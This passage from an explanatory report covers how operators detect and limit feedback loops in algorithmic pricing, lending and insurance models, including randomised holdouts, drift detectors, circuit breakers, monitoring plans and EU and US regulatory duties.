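Wager and colleagues simulated the pilot using about 100,000 historical records. They fitted the model on half of the records and added artificial feedback to the other half over five simulated periods. To create the feedback, about six rules each raised a feature by a random amount if that feature was already high and the prediction was above a cutoff. The noise would typically move a probability of 50% by only about 2.5 percentage points.

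The method treats feedback as a simple addition to the next prediction. The rules didn't work that way, but the method still recovered the general shape of the feedback, including a sudden jump at the cutoff. However, the researchers had specified where to look for a jump. The average feedback was well within the classifier's ordinary noise, so the pilot suggests the method can give an early warning before a loop becomes serious.

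Two assumptions limit the method's use in the loops described so far. First, it treats the model as fixed, so it measures feedback through a case's inputs but not through retraining. When the model is retrained on thousands of cases, their individual noise largely averages out, even if the loop would amplify an error that the cases shared. Second, the method follows each case separately, but an error in one home's estimate spreads mainly to neighbouring homes.

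An operator could deal with both problems by giving every case in a group, such as every home in a neighbourhood, the same noise and comparing groups. The sample size then becomes the number of neighbourhoods, but neighbourhood averages vary less than individual home values. If the unexplained spread fell from 10 points to 2, detecting a slope of 0.1 would take about 3,100 neighbourhoods. For retraining, each group would need a separately fitted model.

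### Forcing predictions to detect performative drift

A stronger intervention is to replace the model's predictions temporarily. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which does this for streaming data. The method divides cases into groups by one feature and gives everyone in a group the same prediction. After a fixed number of cases, the groups swap predictions.

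For example, a lender might approve applicants with incomes above a threshold and refuse the rest, then do the opposite for the next 1,000 applicants. If approving people attracts similar applicants, a group will become more common while its members are being approved. The method measures how the frequency of each class changes during every trial period and tests whether the change depends on the prediction. Drift from outside causes doesn't usually follow the timetable of the swaps, so it is unlikely to produce the same pattern.

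In most experiments, Gower-Winter and colleagues simulated 50 streams of 100,000 cases for each setting. Longer trial periods made weak feedback easier to detect. The method remained fairly reliable when outside causes suddenly changed the data, unless these changes came more often than the swaps. When there was no performative drift, the method falsely detected it in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment, although the statistical test's nominal error rate was 1%.

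They compared the new method with two standard detectors. The first, which looks for rising errors, never detected the performative drift because the feedback made the model more accurate. The second, ADWIN, detected all but the weakest feedback and did better than the new method when the model itself was causing drift, but it can't distinguish that drift from drift with outside causes.

Timing also matters, because an operator who starts testing after the loop has settled may miss the feedback entirely. The new method still worked when it shared the stream with a classifier that guessed at random and handled up to 75% of cases. With a simple threshold rule instead, detection was already worse when the rule handled 25%, because the rule soon pushed the data to a stable state.

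No suitable real data existed, so Gower-Winter and colleagues added artificial feedback to three public datasets. In the loan and water quality data, the method detected nearly all the feedback except the weakest. It failed on credit card data, where only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent, so it may also fail for insurance lines with rare claims. The method also requires deliberately wrong decisions, and a lender that approved every low-income applicant for a month could lose far more than one that added a point of noise to its scores.

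### Randomised decisions and holdouts

An operator can check whether its forecasts are still right by randomising the decisions that follow from them. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a hospital model that predicts which patients will need readmission. Doctors give high-risk patients a follow-up appointment, which makes readmission less likely, so the forecasts look too high.

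Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of readmission without a follow-up and 20% with one. If 90% get a follow-up, about 22% of the 1,000 are readmitted, and the model's forecast of 40% looks badly wrong. But if the hospital chose the other 100 patients at random, about 40 of them are readmitted, which agrees with the forecast. The hospital can give each of these patients a weight of 10, since each had a one-in-ten chance of missing the follow-up, and use the weighted results in a CUSUM. The estimate is less precise because it depends on 100 patients instead of 1,000.

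In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a CUSUM without this correction was the fastest method at detecting a decline in the model's performance when it affected all patients, but among the slowest in other cases. Randomised data sped up detection only when the decline affected patients whose treatment was otherwise rare. The best approach checked for overconfident forecasts in each subgroup. It worked about as well without randomisation as with it, provided the hospital had recorded everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

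A holdout is a randomly chosen comparison group that the model's forecasts don't affect. Suppose a bank's model forecasts a 12% default rate for 10,000 borrowers, and the bank would normally charge them all a high interest rate. It picks 1,000 at random and charges them the standard rate instead. If 12% of the other 9,000 default but only 8% of the holdout do, the high rate caused a third of the defaults in the main group. The standard error of the difference is about 0.9 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the holdout, the bank would have seen defaults match its forecast and concluded that the forecast was right.

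### When rivals contaminate the holdout

Customers in a holdout aren't exposed to the firm's own model, but they are still affected by how rivals react to its use on other customers. The two sellers in the pricing example each sell 100 − 2p + r units a day, where p is the seller's own price and r is the rival's. Suppose both charge $30, and one then installs an algorithm that charges $40 but keeps a random 5% of shoppers at $30 as a holdout. Its rival notices the usual price of $40 and matches it for everyone.

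The table shows what the first seller would sell each day if all shoppers were in the same situation.

| | Seller's price | Rival's price | Units sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the algorithm | $30 | $30 | 70 | $2,100 |
| Holdout shoppers afterwards | $30 | $40 | 80 | $2,400 |
| Other shoppers afterwards | $40 | $40 | 60 | $2,400 |

Revenue rose by $300 because the rival followed the algorithm's price increase, and nearly all shoppers now pay a third more. The holdout suggests that the algorithm made no difference to revenue because the holdout shoppers, who still get the lower price, buy from this seller more often now that its rival is more expensive.

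The comparison still correctly shows that the seller loses two sales for each dollar it adds to its own price while its rival's price stays the same. The sellers in the earlier example got this number wrong, so a holdout can correct a demand estimate even though it fails to measure the loop through the rival.

Lending holdouts have the same weakness. A bank may charge its holdout borrowers the standard rate, but another lender that treats the bank's usual decisions as signs of risk may have tightened its terms for similar people. If this causes some holdout borrowers to default on both loans, the holdout's default rate also rises, and the bank will underestimate the effect of its model.

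### Randomising by market or period

To include rivals' reactions, the seller has to randomise whole markets. It could switch on its algorithm in 20 of 40 towns, chosen at random, and compare average prices and sales in those towns with the other 20. Local rivals would react only where the algorithm was running, so the comparison would include their reactions.

The test's ability to detect a difference then depends on the number of towns, not the number of shoppers. If average prices normally vary between towns with a standard deviation of $4, a test with 40 towns has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about $3.50, so it would easily detect an increase from $30 to $40. A single national rival that sets one price everywhere could still spoil the test, because its reaction to the algorithm would also affect the towns where the algorithm isn't used.

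A seller with only one market can randomise periods instead, for example by switching the algorithm on and off in randomly chosen weeks. But effects carry over from one period to the next. After a week without the algorithm, 21% of an effect remains if the loop gain is 0.8 per day, and 70% remains if it is 0.95. The periods therefore have to be longest for the loops that correct errors most slowly, which are the ones an operator most needs to find. Home-value errors might take a year or more to fade, and a lender that refits its model once a year could need decades.

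The timing also has to be random, so that rivals' price tests coincide only by chance. If they regularly coincided, they would bring back the mistaken demand estimates described earlier.

### What only pooled data can show

Some causes become clear only in the combined records of several firms. Suppose the lender in the PSI table has one rival of the same size, which started with the same mix of applicants and gains exactly the applicants the first lender loses.

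| Credit score | First lender now | Second lender now | Both together, before and now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 600 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 600–659 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 660–719 | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| 720 and above | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| PSI | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0 |

The first lender might conclude from its own records that the economy is getting worse. The pooled records show that the same applicants have only moved between lenders. A regulator or credit bureau that compiled such figures could distinguish this drift from a recession, which would also change the pooled figures. It would have to count each person once, because applicants often try several lenders.

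A pool can also reveal mistaken refusals by matching one lender's refusals with another's repayment records. This evidence is imperfect because the second lender chose its borrowers and may have offered different terms.

Measuring the whole loop also requires more than one firm to cooperate. A firm that adds noise to its own outputs can follow the effects on its later predictions and on any rival prices it can observe, but it usually can't tell how a rival's errors would spread. If each firm added independent noise and reported it to a regulator, the regulator could estimate every firm's effect on every other and calculate the spectral radius for the market. It could also make sure that the firms' tests didn't coincide. Feng and colleagues list interactions between several algorithms as a subject that monitoring research still has to study, so this scheme remains a proposal without field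 results.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) describes the testing of drift detectors as poorly standardised, so differences between firms' alarms might partly reflect differences in their detection software. Even a complete pool of lenders' data would contain no repayment records for people whom every lender had refused.

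## Limits, responses and legal duties for operators

When a monitor or a randomised test points to a feedback loop, operators usually have to act before they know the cause. They can limit what the agent does, slow its learning, replace it, or hand its decisions to people. Most of these responses reduce the harm without correcting the error.

| Response | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
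| Price bounds tied to cost | Upward spirals and price wars below cost | Sales at unusual but justified prices |
| Limit on change per period | Sudden jumps and growing swings | Slower reactions to real changes |
| Circuit breaker | Loops too fast for staff to catch | Lost business during false alarms |
| Slower or staggered retraining | Overshooting | Models that lag behind the market |
| Fallback to an earlier model | Damage from a bad refit | Whatever the newer model had learned correctly |
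| Manual review | Errors that a person can check against outside facts | Staff time and delay |

### Limits on prices

A cap can hide an error. If the price of the book about flies had been capped at $500, bordeebook's rule would have kept producing a price of $634, its usual multiple of profnath's $499.15. A seller that logs only the prices it charges would miss the error, so it should log the uncapped prices too. A cap can also stop a learning agent from correcting itself, because a price that never moves provides no evidence of how customers respond to other prices.

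If a price limit is based on cost, the cost figure has to come from outside the feedback loop. Eisen guessed that bordeebook planned to fill orders by buying profnath's copy. If he was right, bordeebook's cost was profnath's price, and a ceiling of 1.5 times cost would have risen along with the two sellers' prices and never taken effect.

Limiting the size of each change mainly delays the growth of an error. If bordeebook could have raised its price by only 5% a day, the book would still have reached $23.7 million, but in about eight months instead of seven weeks. The same limit on price cuts would have slowed the return to normal, so it makes sense to exempt moves towards a cost-based price. Limits help more when agents overshoot. If the four car dealers could change their forecasts by at most $50 a round, their swings would typically stop growing at about $25 on either side of the stable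 price.

A circuit breaker suspends automatic decisions when a reading crosses a threshold. Suppose a seller halts any price that is 50% above its median for the past 30 days. A steady price that starts rising 27% a round would trip the breaker in the second round. A price that rises 1% a day would never trip it, because the price stays about 17% above that median, even though it rises 38-fold in a year. Comparing the price with cost, or with the price on a fixed date, avoids this problem.

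Circuit breakers can also make things worse if many firms set them at the same level and so withdraw at once. Varying the levels reduces this risk, as it did in Saurabh Kohli's simulated stock market.

### Changing or replacing the model

Slower retraining helps agents that overshoot, but it only delays the growth of an error in a self-fulfilling loop. An operator with several models can also retrain them at different times, so that each adapts to the latest versions of the others. This makes faults easier to trace, because only one model has changed when results shift.

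Going back to an earlier model works if a particular refit introduced the fault. The operators of the British visa tool could have returned to a version fitted only to real visa breaches. The lender that refuses Group B has no such version, because all its earlier models refused the group too. A fallback also can't undo changes to borrowers' credit records or rivals' prices, and other systems may have adapted to the newer model. The operator should therefore run the old model alongside the current one before switching. For a seller, a fixed markup over cost may be a safer fallback than an old model that also follows rivals' prices.

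Manual review adds outside data only if the reviewers judge independently. The visa officers did not judge independently because they saw the tool's ratings. A lender can reduce this problem by hiding the model's score from reviewers in a random sample of cases. But no reviewer can see whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Actuaries Digital suggests that operators may have to restrict their use of algorithms where poor predictions do serious harm.

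### A monitoring plan for a pricing system

For every price, a seller should log the model version, the cost figure, the rivals' prices and when the software read them. It should also log the price the model proposed, the price charged, and any limit or random variation that explains the difference.

Its outside data should include supplier invoices and the results of small price changes that it keeps making at random times. These experiments can be cheap. In the earlier two-seller example, a seller charging the competitive price of $33.33 earns $2,222 a day and loses only about $2 a day if it moves its price by $1.

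| Trigger | First response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The price leaves a range based on invoices | Freeze the price | Software freezes it; the pricing manager restarts it |
| A limit overrides the model on more than one day in ten | Look for a loop behind the overrides | Pricing manager |
| A noise test estimates a loop gain above 0.8 | Give rivals' prices less weight | Independent reviewer |
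| Random price increases lose clearly more sales than the model predicts | Refit the demand model using the random changes | Independent reviewer |
| Margins rise while rivals' prices move in step | Check whether the software punishes price cuts | Legal department |

The numbers are starting points that each seller would have to adjust. A seller with very accurate cost data, for example, might tolerate a loop gain above 0.8.

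The pricing team shouldn't make all these decisions, because an error that competitors share can raise profits. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which applies to banks, describes a suitable role for the reviewer. It calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to force changes.

### A monitoring plan for underwriting

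A lender needs records of everyone who applies, including those it refuses. For each application, it should log the data available at the time, the score, the model version, the decision, the terms and any change a reviewer made. If a randomised test was used to decide approval, the lender should also record the applicant's probability of being approved, because it needs that figure to weight the results correctly.

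The most important outside data are repayment records from a small, ongoing random sample of applicants the model would refuse. The lender should also keep a holdout group of borrowers on standard terms, its original development data, and regional unemployment figures. Where the law allows, it can buy records of how refused applicants repaid other lenders.

| Trigger | First response | Who decides |
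|---|---|---|
| Refusals or predicted outcomes appear in the training data as real defaults | Block the refit | Software, automatically |
| The PSI exceeds 0.1 against the latest baseline or 0.25 against the original one | Check for data faults and changes at rival lenders | Model owner |
| Randomly approved applicants from a refused group repay clearly above break-even | Start approving the group and refit | Credit committee |
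| Holdout borrowers default clearly less often than similar borrowers on higher rates | Lower the rates and stop treating those defaults as evidence of the borrowers' original risk | Credit committee |
| Refusals rise after two refits in a row, but defaults in the random sample don't | Pause retraining and test the earlier model | Independent reviewer |

An insurer can use the same plan with claims instead of defaults, but it will need many more random approvals because claims are rarer. A small insurer might have to combine several years of results before changing anything.

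The lender should continue the random sample even when every other monitor looks normal. If it stopped the sample to save money, its only warning signs about refused applicants would be the first two triggers and a rise in refusals, and none of these would reveal the error about Group B.

### The European Union's rules

The clearest legal duty concerning feedback loops, in Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such loops. High-risk systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.

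Article 15 does not define "continue to learn". A model that updates itself after every case clearly qualifies, but a lender that refits its model once a year and releases it as a new version could argue that its system doesn't.

Other parts of the Act narrow this gap. Article 10 requires providers to examine training data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such biases tend to increase gradually. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists feedback loops among the causes of data shifts, which can make a model's performance less consistent whether or not it keeps learning.

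The duties depend on the system's purpose. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the categories, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. These two categories don't cover car and home insurance, loans to companies, or ordinary online prices.

Whether a system is high-risk depends heavily on its purpose, as examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* show. A credit agency's score is high-risk even if a different company uses it to approve loans. Software that values only the collateral for a loan is not high-risk, so a mortgage lender's home-value model could fall outside Article 15(4) even if its errors feed back into house prices. The Commission's classification guidelines, which will help determine which life and health insurance pricing models are high-risk, were still a draft in July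 2026, according to Hadjistyllis's *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply to lenders or insurers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed the rules for both from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Systems in use before that date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A lender therefore needs to know whether a routine refit of an old scoring model counts as a significant change, because if it doesn't, the model may never have to comply.

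Firms also lack agreed ways to show that they comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Insurers will assess their own compliance without an outside audit, according to Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing.

Other insurance systems remain under older laws. The *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, explains to national supervisors how those laws apply to AI. It creates no new requirements and excludes systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, so it matters most for products such as car and home insurance.

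EIOPA expects insurers to use measurements that can reveal model drift, keep records that allow others to reproduce a model, and take responsibility for models they buy. It also wants them to test for direct software connections to other AI systems, but that test would miss two insurers that affect each other only through shared customers. EIOPA doesn't mention feedback loops in its opinion, but it does expect insurers to document limitations in their training data, which would seem to include missing claims records for people they turned away.

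### Rules in the United States

On April 17, 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new version applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the new guidance, but they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

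The Federal Reserve text of the guidance recommends that banks assess risk across all their models, including the risk from shared data and assumptions. It also recommends comparing forecasts with real outcomes and adjusting or rebuilding any model that misses the bank's performance thresholds. But a forecast that causes the defaults it predicts would pass that comparison, and a bank that considers only its own models would miss a feedback loop that runs through another lender. Banks that use AI agents have even less guidance. In its bulletin, the OCC promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, and an opinion article in American Banker argued that bankers would have to solve many of the problems themselves.

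The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. It takes effect in a state only when that state's regulator issues it, and about half had done so by 2025. Those regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for managing AI, test their models for errors, unfair discrimination and drift, and check the suppliers of models and data. They can ask to see the records. The bulletin covers more kinds of insurance than the AI Act's high-risk category, but its drift tests have the same weaknesses as ordinary monitoring.

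Recent state laws on pricing algorithms mostly concern coordination between competitors. California's Assembly Bill 325, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers algorithms that use competitors' data and that two or more firms use. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing another firm to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. Since December 15, 2025, New York has restricted landlords' use of software that combines data from several property owners to recommend rents. Another New York law requires many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has set a price using the customer's personal data.

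These laws could apply to a software supplier that coordinates its clients' prices. They don't clearly apply to two sellers whose separate programs react only to each other's public prices, as in the case of the book about flies. They also don't require sellers to check whether they have misjudged demand because they ignored their rivals.

### When every firm complies and the loop continues

Most of these rules apply to one firm or one system at a time. In the earlier example of two agents whose shared error grows by 10% a round, both firms could truthfully report that their systems were stable, because each agent is stable when tested alone.

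Each firm also has to change less if they fix this loop together. If both reduce their response to the other's error, each has to cut it by just over 20% to bring the spectral radius below 1. If only one acts, it has to cut its response by more than 36%. That firm would give up more of whatever it gained by following its rival, while the other would benefit without changing anything.

A supervisor that could see several firms' data could divide this work among them and spread the cost of exploration. If ten lenders each approved 20 random applicants from Group B, they would collect as many repayment records as one lender that approved 200. If the lenders' low estimate turned out to be right, each would lose about $1,000 instead of one losing $10,000. The results would be harder to combine if the lenders offered different terms, so the supervisor would have to standardise the test loans.

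Cost is one objection to such a scheme. Every firm would have to record its decisions in the same format, and a small lender would pay much more per loan than a large one. The supervisor would also need staff who could distinguish the effects of a feedback loop from those of a recession. The supervisor could limit these costs by starting with markets where a few firms or suppliers account for most decisions, and by asking smaller firms only for occasional samples.

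Confidentiality is harder to protect. Matching one lender's refusals with another's repayments requires tracking individual borrowers across firms, and a detailed record of decisions could reveal how a firm's model works. Replacing names with codes helps, but unusual combinations of income, address and loan size can still identify people. Publishing only totals doesn't always protect firms either. In a market with two lenders, each can subtract its own figures from the total to get the other's.

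Sharing data could even create the problem that supervision is meant to prevent, because sellers that see each other's prices can retaliate against price cuts. Germany's public database of petrol prices let researchers study the effects of pricing software, but it also lets stations monitor their competitors' prices. A joint timetable for retraining would raise similar concerns if competitors negotiated it among themselves.

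For these reasons, firms should send detailed records only to the supervisor, which could give each firm its own results and publish market-wide figures after a delay. The supervisor could also set the dates for tests and refits, so that competitors would not need to discuss them. It should avoid requiring every firm to use the same model or the same breaker settings, because that would make firms more likely to fail at the same time. No regulator has yet shown that such a scheme works for feedback loops, so a sensible start would be a trial in one market, with a fixed end date and a published estimate of its costs.
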